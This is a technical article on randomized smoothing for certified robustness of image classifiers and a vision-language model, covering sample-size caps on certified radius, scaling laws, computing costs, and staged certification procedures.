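The approximation √(2 ln m) for the largest certifiable radius in units of σ, where m = n/ln(1/α), grows with n at about the right rate but is too high at practical sample sizes. At n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, it gives 4.38 instead of 3.81 because it omits a factor of 1/(z√(2π)) from the Gaussian tail probability at z. The corrected version, √(2 ln m − ln(4π ln m)), gives 3.79.

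For planning, the more useful question is how many samples a given radius r requires at the very least. Solving the cap for n gives

n = ln(1/α) / (−ln Φ(r/σ))

| Target radius | Smallest n at α = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 1σ | 40 |
| 2σ | 301 |
| 3σ | 5,114 |
| 4σ | about 218,000 |
| 5σ | about 24 million |

Cohen and colleagues write that certifying a radius of 4σ would take roughly 10⁵ samples. That is the right order of magnitude, but the largest radius that can be certified with exactly 100,000 samples is 3.81σ.

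These figures are minimums that apply when every vote is for the same class. An input with some votes for other classes needs more samples to reach the same radius, and if its true p_A is below Φ(r/σ), no number of samples is enough.

Raising σ increases the maximum certified radius without requiring more samples, but the heavier noise reduces accuracy. At σ = 0.5, 100,000 samples can certify a radius of at most 1.91. Doubling σ doubles that to 3.81, whereas reaching 3.81 at σ = 0.5 would take more than 500 trillion samples.

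### Changing the failure probability hardly helps

The cap depends on α and n only through α^(1/n), so squaring α has the same effect as halving n. At 100,000 samples, lowering α from 0.001 to 0.000001 reduces the cap from 3.81σ to 3.64σ, which is also the cap for 50,000 samples at α = 0.001. With 100,000 samples, the cap is 3.91σ at α = 0.01 and 4.01σ at α = 0.05, so raising α from 0.001 to 0.05 increases the cap by about 5 per cent and the accepted risk of a false certificate fiftyfold.

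Cohen and colleagues varied α on ImageNet and found that it made little difference to certified accuracy. A strict α is preferable, since making α a thousand times smaller reduces the radius on these inputs no more than halving the number of samples does.

The randomized Clopper–Pearson bound turns the sharp cap into a soft one. When all votes agree, its equation becomes W × Lⁿ = α, where W is the extra random number between 0 and 1, so

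L = (α/W)^(1/n)

The randomized bound is the ordinary bound with α/W instead of α. With 100,000 samples, it gives about 2.4 per cent of unanimous inputs a radius above 4σ. Randomization can therefore occasionally certify a radius well beyond the cap, but it does not replace drawing more samples.

### The sudden drop in accuracy curves

The radius cap predicts where a published curve of certified accuracy "plummets to zero", as Cohen and colleagues put it. With 100,000 samples, the drop should come at a radius of 0.46 for σ = 0.12, 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.91 for σ = 0.5.

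Cohen and colleagues' tables match these values. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.12, certified accuracy is 60 per cent at radius 0.25 and zero at radius 0.5. At σ = 0.25, accuracy is 25 per cent at radius 0.75 and zero at radius 1.0. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, accuracy is 29 per cent at radius 1.5 and zero at radius 2.0.

A summary table in the paper's introduction lists 19 per cent certified accuracy at radius 2.0 for σ = 0.5, but that radius is above the cap for 100,000 samples. The detailed table in the appendix lists zero at that radius for σ = 0.5 and 19 per cent for σ = 1, so the summary table almost certainly has the wrong σ.

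Better training does not change the radius at which certified accuracy drops to zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) compares seven training methods on CIFAR-10. At σ = 0.25, their certified accuracies range from 32 to 48 per cent at radius 0.75, and all seven are zero at 1.0. A zero in a table of such results therefore does not show whether the model is fragile at that radius or robust well beyond it.

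The drop also affects which noise level appears best. On ImageNet at radius 2.0, certified accuracy is 19 per cent with σ = 1 and zero with σ = 0.5. But 2.0 is exactly 4σ when σ = 0.5. With at least 218,000 samples, σ = 0.5 might certify some images at that radius, though the published figures don't show how many.

Cohen and colleagues also projected how their curves would change with more samples, assuming that the vote shares stayed the same. This assumption is optimistic for inputs with unanimous votes. If p_A is 0.99999, the chance of a unanimous vote in 100,000 samples is 37 per cent, but a million samples would contain about ten votes for other classes. After a unanimous vote in 100,000 samples, the projection to a million would give a radius of 4.35σ. Actually drawing a million samples would certify about 4.06σ, and even knowing p_A exactly would justify only 4.26σ.

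### A scaling law for inputs below the cap

Most inputs do not get unanimous votes, and for them the loss in certified radius from a small sample depends on p_A. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100x Sample Efficiency* (Seferis, Kollias and Cheng, 2024) derives a simple formula for this loss in four steps.

1. Replace the Clopper–Pearson bound by the normal approximation. On average the lower bound is then about p_A − t, where t = z√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n).
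2. Put this into the radius formula, which gives an average radius of about σΦ⁻¹(p_A − t).
3. Replace Φ⁻¹ by an approximation that Shore published in 1982 for probabilities of at least one half, Φ⁻¹(p) ≈ (p^0.135 − (1 − p)^0.135)/0.1975.
4. Expand the result in powers of t and keep only the first-order term.

Shore's formula approximates Φ⁻¹(p) accurately over most of the range. It gives 1.281 at p = 0.9 and 2.337 at p = 0.99, where the exact values are 1.282 and 2.326. It is too low when p is very close to 1, because it never exceeds 5.06 while Φ⁻¹(p) grows without limit.

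After the fourth step, the proportion of the radius lost to sampling is a function of p_A multiplied by z/√n. Seferis and colleagues plot this function and treat it as constant for p_A between 0.8 and 1, with a value of 1.64. The constant then carries over to the average over a whole test set:

average radius with n samples / average radius with exact probabilities ≈ 1 − 1.64 z/√n

The noise level σ cancels out. If p_A is instead spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the constant rises from 1.64 to 2.

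Seferis and colleagues set z to the 1 − α/2 quantile of the normal distribution, which is 3.29 at α = 0.001, although a one-sided bound requires only 3.09. The larger value overstates the approximation's own loss by about 6 per cent, but this partly offsets the normal approximation's tendency to give too high a bound. With p_A = 0.9 and 1,000 samples, the normal bound is 0.871 with z = 3.09 and 0.869 with z = 3.29, while the Clopper–Pearson bound is 0.867.

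With z = 3.29, the law predicts a 54 per cent loss of radius at 100 samples, 17 per cent at 1,000, 5 per cent at 10,000 and 2 per cent at 100,000. Below about 30 samples, it predicts a negative radius, so it is useless there.

The loss is not really constant in p_A. Without Shore's approximation, the coefficient of z/√n is

√(p_A(1 − p_A)) / (φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A)) × Φ⁻¹(p_A))

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. It is 1.7 at p_A = 0.8, falls to 1.3 around 0.95 and is back at 1.6 by 0.99. Beyond that it climbs steeply, to 3.0 at 0.999 and 6.8 at 0.9999. It also climbs towards one half, reaching 5.0 at 0.6. The value 1.64 is a reasonable average for the middle of the range.

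### Tests on image classifiers

*Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* uses the networks that Cohen and colleagues released, with α = 0.001, on every 20th CIFAR-10 test image and every 100th ImageNet test image. The table shows the average radius at smaller sample sizes n as a share of the average radius at the largest n reported.

| Test set | 100 samples | 1,000 samples |
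|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.12 | 51% | 81% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 53% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 55% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1 | 55% | 87% |
| Scaling law, relative to 10,000 samples | 49% | 88% |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.25 | 44% | 70% |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | 44% | 82% |
| ImageNet, σ = 1 | 49% | 76% |
| Scaling law, relative to 100,000 samples | 47% | 84% |

The largest ImageNet sample is labelled 10,000 but was probably 100,000. The average radii in that column are 0.477, 0.734 and 0.875, which nearly match the 0.476, 0.733 and 0.875 that Sun and colleagues report for ordinary noise-trained networks with 100,000 samples. The accompanying text also describes a reduction from 100,000 to 100. The 82 per cent for σ = 0.5 looks like a mistake too, because it implies that the average radius rose by 28 per cent between 500 and 1,000 samples, compared with 10 or 11 per cent at the other two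 noise levels.

On CIFAR-10 the law's predictions are all within about seven percentage points of the measured results, which is good for a formula with no fitted parameters. On ImageNet it works well at 100 samples but underestimates the drop in average radius at 1,000. It predicts a 16 per cent drop, but the measured drop was 30 per cent at σ = 0.25 and 24 per cent at σ = 1.

The likely reason is the radius cap. A test set's average certified radius equals the area under its curve of certified accuracy against radius, so one can estimate from a published curve how much of the average lies beyond a given cap. In Sun and colleagues' ImageNet results for noise-trained networks at σ = 1, about 17 per cent of the area lies beyond a radius of 2.5, just above the cap for 1,000 samples. On CIFAR-10 it is about 1 per cent. Cutting n to 1,000 removes all of that area, in addition to the smaller losses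 that the law describes.

### A refined law, and vision-language models

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* extends the law to networks that answer questions about images in text, with weaker assumptions about p_A. Most of the test inputs must have p_A above 0.7 instead of 0.8, and the values need not be evenly spread. It also compares two finite sample sizes, n and a larger N:

average radius with n samples / average radius with N samples ≈ (1 − 1.64 z/√n) / (1 − 1.64 z/√N)

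The relaxation to 0.7 makes the approximation less accurate, since the true coefficient there is 2.5. This has a limited effect on an average because an input with p_A = 0.7 has a radius of only 0.52σ even with exact probabilities.

In the experiment, LLaVA 1.6 receives a harmful request together with an image, which an attacker can alter to make the model comply. The procedure adds noise with σ = 0.5 to the image, keeps the text fixed, and uses a second language model, Gemma 2, to classify each answer as harmful or not. This reduces free text to two classes, so the ordinary certificate applies and guarantees that the smoothed system continues to refuse under any small change to the image.

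Averaged over the requests, the radius from 100 samples was about 60 per cent of that from 1,000 samples and about half of that from 10,000. The refined law predicts 56 and 49 per cent. Using fewer samples matters more here than for an image classifier, because the model must write an answer for each vote.

The second model's mistakes can also limit the radius. Suppose LLaVA always refuses, but Gemma mislabels 1 per cent of the answers. The vote share for "harmless" approaches 0.99, and the certified radius cannot exceed 2.33σ however many samples the user draws. The paper proves that ignoring such errors is safe with two classes if Gemma errs equally often in both directions and less than half the time. If the error rate ε is known, the user can recover the lost radius by replacing the lower bound L with (L − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

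### When a hundredth of the samples is enough

The promise of "100x sample efficiency" depends on the starting number of samples. Under the scaling law, going from 100,000 samples to 1,000 reduces the average radius by 16 per cent, but going from 10,000 to 100 reduces it by about half. On ImageNet, the average radius actually fell by 24 to 30 per cent when going from 100,000 samples to 1,000, excluding the anomalous value at σ = 0.5.

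The result also depends on how p_A is distributed over the inputs. The next table gives the radius that CERTIFY returns, in units of σ, when the class gets its expected number of votes.

| p_A | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | 100,000 samples | Exact p_A | Share kept from 100,000 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | abstains | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 53% |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.26 | 1.28 | 88% |
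| 0.99 | 1.35 | 1.98 | 2.29 | 2.33 | 86% |
| 0.999 | 1.50 | 2.36 | 3.00 | 3.09 | 79% |
| 0.9999 | 1.50 | 2.46 | 3.49 | 3.72 | 71% |
| 1 | 1.50 | 2.46 | 3.81 | infinite | 65% |

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* states that the ratio of 84 per cent also holds for the radius of each input. This is roughly correct for p_A between 0.8 and 0.99, but an input near a tie keeps only about half of its already small radius, and a very robust input loses about a third because of the cap. The hundredfold reduction in samples is therefore worthwhile for a test set whose inputs mostly fall between these extremes.

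Seferis and colleagues assume that very few inputs have p_A below one half, but this is often false. Sun and colleagues find that 20 to 50 per cent of CIFAR-10 images have a correct-class probability below one half after training. The law still holds, because such inputs contribute a radius of zero for every n and so do not affect the ratio.

A small number of samples is not enough if the user needs a particular large radius. At σ = 0.5 on ImageNet, 29 per cent of the images have a certified radius of at least 1.5 with 100,000 samples. Certifying that radius, which is 3σ, takes at least 5,114 samples, so the certified accuracy at 1.5 is zero with 1,000 samples.

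Seferis and colleagues' second law, for certified accuracy, predicts a much smaller loss. An input counts towards certified accuracy at radius r if its lower bound on p_A is at least p₀ = Φ(r/σ). Sampling puts this bound at most z/(2√n) below p_A, so an input drops out only if its p_A is within that distance above p₀. If p_A is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, such inputs make up at most z/√n of the test set, or 10 percentage points at n = 1,000. The actual loss at radius 1.5 is 29 points, because far more images have p_A close to 1 than there would be under an even spread.

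The later paper drops the assumption of an even spread and claims the limit only on average over all thresholds p₀ between 0.5 and 1. This makes the claim safer but less informative about large radii. With 1,000 samples, every radius beyond the cap corresponds to a threshold above 0.993, so these radii have a combined weight of only 1.4 per cent in the average. Yet they take up more than a third of the horizontal axis on a curve that 100,000 samples would extend to 3.81σ. In the LLaVA experiment, using 100 samples instead of 10,000 reduced certified accuracy, averaged over radii, by about 15 per cent. This is well within the limit, but the average is of little use to someone who needs a specific large radius.

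### What this does to the average certified radius

The average certified radius reduces a whole accuracy curve to one number, and inputs classified with very high confidence dominate it. With 100,000 samples, one image with p_A = 0.999 adds as much to the total as twelve images with p_A = 0.6. Small increases in p_A add the most radius near 1. Sun and colleagues point out that raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about as much radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76.

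The sample size determines how much these inputs can contribute, so it can change which of two models looks better. Sun and colleagues show this with two artificial classifiers at σ = 1 and α = 0.001, on a test set with two equally common classes. One always returns the same class, so its vote is unanimous on every input and correct on half of them. The other classifies every input correctly, with p_A = 0.9.

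| Samples n | Always the same class | p_A = 0.9 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

As the number of samples grows, the classifier with the higher average certified radius changes twice, and above 200 samples the useless classifier always has the higher average. Its average is half the radius cap and grows without limit, while the other classifier's average can never exceed 1.28. Sun and colleagues prove more generally that a classifier that always gives the same answer can reach any average certified radius, given enough samples.

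The cap grows slowly, so this is less of a concern in practice. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, a constant classifier at σ = 1 has an average certified radius of a tenth of the cap, or 0.38 with 100,000 samples. An ordinary network trained with noise averages 0.534. The constant classifier would need about 150 million samples per image to match it.

The number of samples is more likely to change the ranking of real training methods. In Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results at σ = 1, MACER has a marginally higher average certified radius (0.760) than consistency regularization (0.757), which trains a network to give the same answer under different noise. But more of MACER's average comes from large radii. Up to a radius of 2.5, the area under the accuracy curve is about 0.66 for MACER and 0.68 for consistency regularization. An evaluation with 1,000 samples can't certify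 a radius above 2.46, so it would probably reverse the order.

For the same reason, the scaling law may be too optimistic for newer models. It was tested on networks trained only on noisy images. For such a network on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, radii beyond 2.5 contribute about 1 per cent of the average certified radius. For the strongest model in Sun and colleagues' comparison, they contribute about 15 per cent, all of which would be lost with 1,000 samples, in addition to any other losses.

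Sun and colleagues built that strongest model to make a point about the average certified radius. They discarded training images with low p_A, gave more weight to images with a large certified radius, and chose noise that was especially likely to cause errors. The average certified radius rose from 0.534 to 0.844, the highest of the seven methods, while accuracy at radius zero fell from 51.5 to 42.0 per cent. The other recent methods also raise the average but lower accuracy at radius zero. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that these methods bring real progress at large radii, but they want researchers to stop using the average. Of 13 papers from major conferences between 2020 and 2024, they found seven that claimed the best results based only on this average.

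When n and α are fixed, they recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels. When sample sizes differ, they recommend publishing the distribution of estimated p_A over the test set, measured with a large n such as 100,000. A reader can then estimate what any smaller sample would certify, including the largest radius it could reach. The distribution is less useful for larger samples, because 100,000 votes cannot distinguish a p_A of 0.99999 from 1.

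One proposal is to call one model better than another only if, at every threshold from one half to 1, it has more inputs with p_A above that threshold. Changing the number of samples n cannot reverse this ranking, but often neither model ranks above the other. For example, on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, the noise-trained network certifies more images than any of the other six models at small radii and fewer at large radii.

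## What sampling costs in computing time

A larger sample increases the certified radius slowly, but it increases the computing time in direct proportion. The time for one answer is roughly

time = noisy copies × operations per forward pass / operations per second

where a forward pass is one run of the network on one input. CERTIFY needs 100,100 passes at the standard settings, and PREDICT can manage with 100. Drawing the noise adds little. Because the user fixes n in advance, an easy image costs as much as a hard one, and an abstention costs as much as a certificate.

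### Why papers certify subsets

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues timed their procedures on an RTX 2080 Ti, a 2018 graphics card (GPU). Certifying an ImageNet image took 110 seconds with ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, and certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds with a 110-layer network. The deeper network was faster because a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values, about a fiftieth as many as an ImageNet image. Predicting the class of an ImageNet image from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds.

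At 110 seconds each, 500 ImageNet images take about 15 hours. All 50,000 validation images would take 64 days, which Park and colleagues give as over 1,500 GPU-hours. The 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 take 42 hours. These totals are for one network at one noise level. Comparing seven training methods at three noise levels on the same GPU would take almost two weeks with 500 ImageNet images, and more than three and a half years with all 50,000.

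Because sampling takes so much computing time, Cohen and colleagues certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set but only 500 ImageNet images, and later papers did the same. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) still does so, picking its 500 ImageNet images at random. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) observe in *LipNeXt* that the computing time needed for sampling has limited most evaluations to 1,000 images or fewer.

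The same computing budget could cover more images with fewer samples each. Certifying all 50,000 validation images with n = 1,000 takes 55 million passes, only a tenth more than certifying 500 images with n = 100,000. The standard error of a certified accuracy near one half would fall from 2.2 percentage points to 0.2. But the smaller n lowers every radius and limits it to at most 2.46σ, so the estimated accuracy would be precise but too low. Using a subset introduces random error in either direction, much of which cancels when two models are tested on the same 500 images. The usual choice of 500 images with n = 100,000 is therefore reasonable for comparing models at large radii. It works less well for comparing results to within a point or two across papers that use different subsets.

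### Timings from 2025 and 2026

Base classifiers have grown larger since 2019. Many recent ones are vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. Others include a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise from pictures. *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes a pipeline that adds Gaussian noise to the image, removes it with the diffusion model, and classifies the cleaned image with an off-the-shelf network. The denoiser and the classifier together count as f, so the certificate still applies, and the classifier doesn't have to be trained on noisy images.

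Each noisy copy now needs a pass through both networks if the denoiser runs once per copy. Diffusion models normally remove noise in many small steps, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) points out that doing so here takes time proportional to the number of steps and lets errors build up.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reports a timing for such a pipeline on CIFAR-10, using a denoiser with 50 million parameters and a vision transformer with 87 million. The table compares it with the 2019 figures and with the timings of standard smoothing in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* and *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*. The last column gives the total GPU time per thousand copies, assuming that the A100 timings for image classifiers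 used one GPU per image.

| Base classifier | Input | Hardware | Copies | Time | GPU-seconds per 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, 2019 | CIFAR-10 | RTX 2080 Ti | 100,000 | 15 s | 0.15 |
| ResNet-110, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | A100 | 100,000 | 9.8 s | 0.10 |
| Denoiser and transformer, 2025 | CIFAR-10 | RTX 4090 | 10,000 | 14.1 s | 1.4 |
| ResNet-50, 2019 | ImageNet | RTX 2080 Ti | 100,000 | 110 s | 1.1 |
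| ResNet-50, 2025 | ImageNet | four V100s | 100,000 | 27.1 s | 1.1 |
| ViT-B/16 transformer, 2026 | ImageNet | A100 | 100,000 | 123.5 s | 1.2 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 2025 | image and text | four A100s | 1,000 | 38 s | 152 |

Larger models have so far offset or outweighed the gains from faster hardware. With the same network, the newer card cuts the CIFAR-10 time by a third. The denoising pipeline takes about nine times as long per copy as the 2019 network did, despite running on a much faster card, and would need well over two minutes for 100,000 copies. On ImageNet the two effects nearly cancel. A ViT-B/16 needs about four times as many operations per image as a ResNet-50, but certification with it on the A100 takes only slightly longer than certification with the ResNet-50 did on the 2080 Ti. LLaVA would take about an hour on four GPUs to process 100,000 copies.

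These measurements understate how fast sampling could run on the best hardware. The V100 dates from 2017 and the A100 from 2020, and none of the timings comes from the H100 GPUs on which Hu and colleagues trained their networks. Speed also depends on software, so two groups can get quite different timings from the same card.

Researchers have partly offset the computing time of the larger models by drawing fewer samples. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* uses 10,000 copies by default, and so does *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026), which certifies the image encoders of vision-language models such as CLIP. This trade-off seems worthwhile at moderate radii, since a better base classifier raises p_A itself, while extra samples only tighten the bound on it. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* lists a denoising pipeline with a certified accuracy of 52 per cent at radius 1.0 and 35 per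 cent at 1.5, using 10,000 copies. Cohen and colleagues got 37 and 29 per cent using 100,000.

Choosing the noise level separately for each input takes more computing time. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* first certifies an estimate of the best σ, which raises the time from 14.1 seconds to 22.6. Multiscale, a competing method that tries up to three noise levels in turn, takes 42 seconds on inputs that need all three.

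### Who pays, and when

A developer who certifies a test set runs the sampling once, before release. No user is waiting for the answer, so the work can run overnight or be spread across many machines. The certificates show how robust the classifier tends to be, but they cover only the test images, and a new input has no certificate until someone computes one.

When a deployed system certifies each query, the operator has to supply the computing time and the user has to wait. Park and colleagues consider this prohibitive for driving or speech recognition, which need answers almost immediately. The wait is longer on small devices. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports the time per certificate for CIFAR-10 images at n = 100,000 on two of them. A Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots, took 92 seconds with ResNet-110 and 33 seconds with SqueezeNet.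 A Raspberry Pi 4 took 691 seconds with SqueezeNet and 240 seconds with ShuffleNet. SqueezeNet and ShuffleNet are both compact networks, and the images are only 32 pixels wide, yet even a four-minute wait would make a certificate of little use to a robot.

A deployed system that skips certification must still run f on noisy copies of each input and take a vote, because the certificate applies to g. If an operator certifies g on a test set but answers queries with a single run of f, those answers have no guarantee. With 100 copies, each prediction takes 100 times as much computation as a single run of f.

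Suppose a service receives a million ImageNet-sized images a day and uses the hardware and network of 2019. One pass per image would take a single card about 20 minutes. Prediction with 100 copies would keep nearly two cards busy around the clock, and certification at the standard settings would need almost 1,300. A small service may find the computing time for prediction acceptable, but would rarely find it acceptable to certify every query, at least with n fixed at 100,000.

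*EXE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of detectors for malicious Windows programs, shows how sampling affects prediction time. The slowest detectors use randomized smoothing and run the network 100 times on shortened copies of each file. The fastest use a "de-randomized" variant, which replaces random sampling with a fixed set of small pieces of the file. One of them runs the network 12 times, but on pieces so small that all 12 runs together take less time than one run on the whole file. The number of runs alone is therefore a poor guide to speed when methods use inputs of different sizes.

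Sampling can also increase the computation needed for training. The method in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* needs an estimated radius for every training image at each candidate noise level. It makes each estimate from 100 copies instead of 10,000, with little loss in the final result, but still spreads the ImageNet work over 128 GPUs. *Feature-Space Smoothing* limits its training set to 5,000 images from 50 ImageNet classes because of the "huge cost of Monte Carlo sampling".

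Some operators may prefer to do more computation in advance and less per query. If preparation takes F passes and reduces the passes per query from c to c′, it breaks even after F/(c − c′) queries. Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the results of sampling, which reduces the passes per query from 10,000 to one. The method broke even after about 50,000 queries on CIFAR-10 and 100,000 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. These numbers match the sizes of the two training sets because preparation consists mainly of running the full sampling procedure on every training image. The method would reduce total computation within days for a busy service, but not for a researcher certifying 500 images.

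### Batching and latency

The noisy copies are independent, so a GPU can process many of them in one batch. If a batch holds B copies, certification with n copies takes about n/B batches, rounded up. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* measures the time for LLaVA on four A100s. It stays near 1.6 seconds up to about 50 copies, which is roughly the time for a single answer. By the formula, 100 copies should take 3.2 seconds and 1,000 should take 32 seconds. The measured times are 2.8 and 38 seconds.

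Batching helps most when the hardware would otherwise be partly idle. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a single query uses little of a large GPU's capacity, and 50 noisy copies can run together in little extra time. The paper cautions that this may not hold in a production service, which already fills its batches with queries from different users. There, running 50 copies takes capacity that could have served 50 other queries.

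Using more GPUs shortens the time needed to certify an image but doesn't reduce the total computation. Four V100s certified an ImageNet image in 27 seconds, using 108 GPU-seconds in total, almost the same as the single GPU in 2019. A hundred V100s could in principle certify an image in about a second if the noisy copies were divided among them.

Memory limits the batch size. The timing on four V100s used batches of 2,000 copies, and the noisy images alone take up 1.2 gigabytes at 32 bits per value. Small devices lack the memory and parallel processors for large batches, so they have to process the copies a few at a time.

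### The alternative of a single pass

Some networks provide a certificate in one forward pass, while CERTIFY needs 100,100 at the standard settings. Hu and colleagues build theirs from layers that never increase the distance between two inputs. A small change to the image can then change the class scores only by a limited amount, so the top score's lead over the next highest gives a certified radius. This guarantee requires no sampling and has no probability of failure.

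The extra passes improve accuracy and allow a free choice of network. The largest model of Hu and colleagues has two billion parameters and certifies 22 per cent of ImageNet images correctly at radius 1.0, compared with 52 per cent for the denoising pipeline with 10,000 copies. Its accuracy without any perturbation is 41 per cent at that setting, compared with 74 per cent for the pipeline. A version trained for small perturbations reaches 57 per cent accuracy without perturbation and certifies 41 per cent of images at radius 0.14. Where an answer has to come within milliseconds, the single-pass network may be the only practical choice. An offline evaluation has time for the sampling and can benefit from the pipeline's higher accuracy.

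## Setting the number of samples in stages or per input

CERTIFY runs the network on 100,100 noisy copies of every image, even when the first 100 predictions leave little doubt about the result. The number of copies an image needs depends on what the user wants to know.

A user may only want to know whether an image is robust at a radius r fixed in advance. This means deciding whether p_A is at least p₀ = Φ(r/σ), which takes few votes unless p_A is close to p₀. Voráček calculates that with a true probability of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.4, 1,000 votes reduce the chance of a wrong decision to about two in a billion. If n is fixed at 100,000, ten votes can be enough to show that certification is hopeless, and the other 99,990 are then wasted. A fixed n can also be too small. If 100,000 votes fall just short of certifying the image, the user cannot draw more and test again, because the first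 test has used all of the allowed error probability α.

At other times the user wants to know the radius to a given precision. A fixed n then gives a much more precise radius for some images than for others. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, about 2,000 noisy copies certify a radius within 0.05 of the one that 100,000 copies would certify. An image with a unanimous vote needs about 67,000 copies to get that close.

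### Testing one radius in stages

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, tackle the yes-or-no decision with a procedure called CERTIFYADP. It starts with a small batch and draws a larger one only if the result is unclear. Their usual batch sizes are 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000. A separate selection sample first picks the class, as in CERTIFY, and each stage then works as follows:

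1. Draw a fresh batch of noisy copies and count the votes for the guessed class.
2. Compute a lower confidence bound on its probability. If this bound certifies the radius r, stop and return the class.
3. Compute an upper confidence bound. If even this bound is too low to certify r, stop and abstain.
4. Otherwise, go on to the next stage, or abstain if this was the last.

Each of the four stages could issue a false certificate, so each lower bound is allowed a failure probability of α/4. At α = 0.001 that is 0.00025 per stage, and the four probabilities add up to at most 0.001. The upper bounds have a separate total failure probability β, also 0.001 in most of the experiments, which the first three stages share equally. If an upper bound fails, the user loses a certificate that more samples might have given, but this failure cannot produce a false one.

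The table works this out for a radius equal to σ, where p₀ is 0.841.

| Stage | Fresh copies | Abstain and stop | Certify and stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 70 votes or fewer | 96 or more |
| 2 | 1,000 | 800 or fewer | 881 or more |
| 3 | 10,000 | 8,287 or fewer | 8,540 or more |
| 4 | 120,000 | all other counts | 101,402 or more |

The first stage certifies the image more than 99 per cent of the time if p_A is 0.99, and almost always rejects it if p_A is 0.5. An image with a p_A of 0.9 usually needs two stages, which use 1,100 copies in total. But at 0.85, just above the threshold, about six runs in seven go through all four stages and use 131,100 copies, a third more than CERTIFY uses.

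Dividing α costs little. With the whole of α, the first stage would need 95 votes instead of 96. After a unanimous vote, a bound at α/4 needs 20 per cent more samples to match a bound at α, which is why the last stage has 120,000 copies. (The exact figure is 120,069, but the shortfall has no practical effect on the radius cap.)

### Where the savings come from

The largest saving that Horváth and colleagues highlight is 55-fold, relative to CERTIFY with 100,000 copies. They obtained it on CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.25 with σ = 0.25, using an ensemble of ten ResNet-110 networks as the base classifier. The table compares this saving with those at larger radii and with those for an ensemble of three ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, using 500 images from each test set.

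| Test set | σ | Radius | Decided in stage 1 | Reached stage 4 | Saving in copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.25 (1σ) | 84.8% | 0.8% | 55-fold |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.50 (2σ) | 20.8% | 3.0% | 18-fold |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.75 (3σ) | 27.4% | 8.6% | 5.7-fold |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.50 (2σ) | 21.2% | 0.8% | 43-fold |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 1.50 (3σ) | 40.2% | 6.0% | 7.6-fold |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 3.50 (3.5σ) | 65.4% | 24.0% | 3.1-fold |

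Certified accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of CERTIFY's in all six cases.

The size of the largest saving depends on a few images. In the 55-fold case, the average image took about 1,810 copies, and the four images that reached the last stage used more than half of all copies. In a second run, without the consensus shortcut described below, three images reached the last stage, and the saving was 67-fold.

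The savings shrink at large radii because small batches cannot certify them. At α/4, certifying a radius of 3σ takes at least 6,140 unanimous votes, so the first two stages can only reject images. A radius of 3.5σ takes about 35,600, so only the last stage can certify it, and all the savings come from rejecting images early when they cannot be certified at that radius.

### Ensembles and consensus

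An ensemble here runs several networks that differ only in their random seeds for training, averages their raw class scores, and returns the class with the highest average. This makes the votes more consistent by reducing the variance of the margin, which is the top class's score minus a rival's. If each network's margin has variance v and any two margins have correlation ζ, the average of k margins has variance

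v × (1 + ζ(k − 1))/k

which falls towards ζv as k grows.

Horváth and colleagues separate the variance due to training from the variance due to noise. For 50 small networks at σ = 0.25, they estimate ζ at about 0 for training and 0.82 for noise. Averaging ten networks therefore removes 90 per cent of the training variance but only 16 per cent of the noise variance, which is what makes a trained classifier's votes differ between noisy copies of an image. With two classes and a normally distributed margin, 16 per cent less noise variance would increase the exact radius by about 9 per cent. Any further gain would have to come from averaging out differences between the networks, some of which tend to predict the wrong class for a given image.

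On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, an ensemble of ten noise-trained networks raised the average certified radius from 0.535 to 0.648. Giving a single network ten times as many samples (one million), for the same total computation, raised it only to 0.552. With consistency regularization, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.756 for the ensemble and 0.752 for the single network. The ensemble still certified more images at every listed radius up to 1.75, but the extra samples let the single network certify some images at radius 2.0, which is above the largest radius the ensemble could certify.

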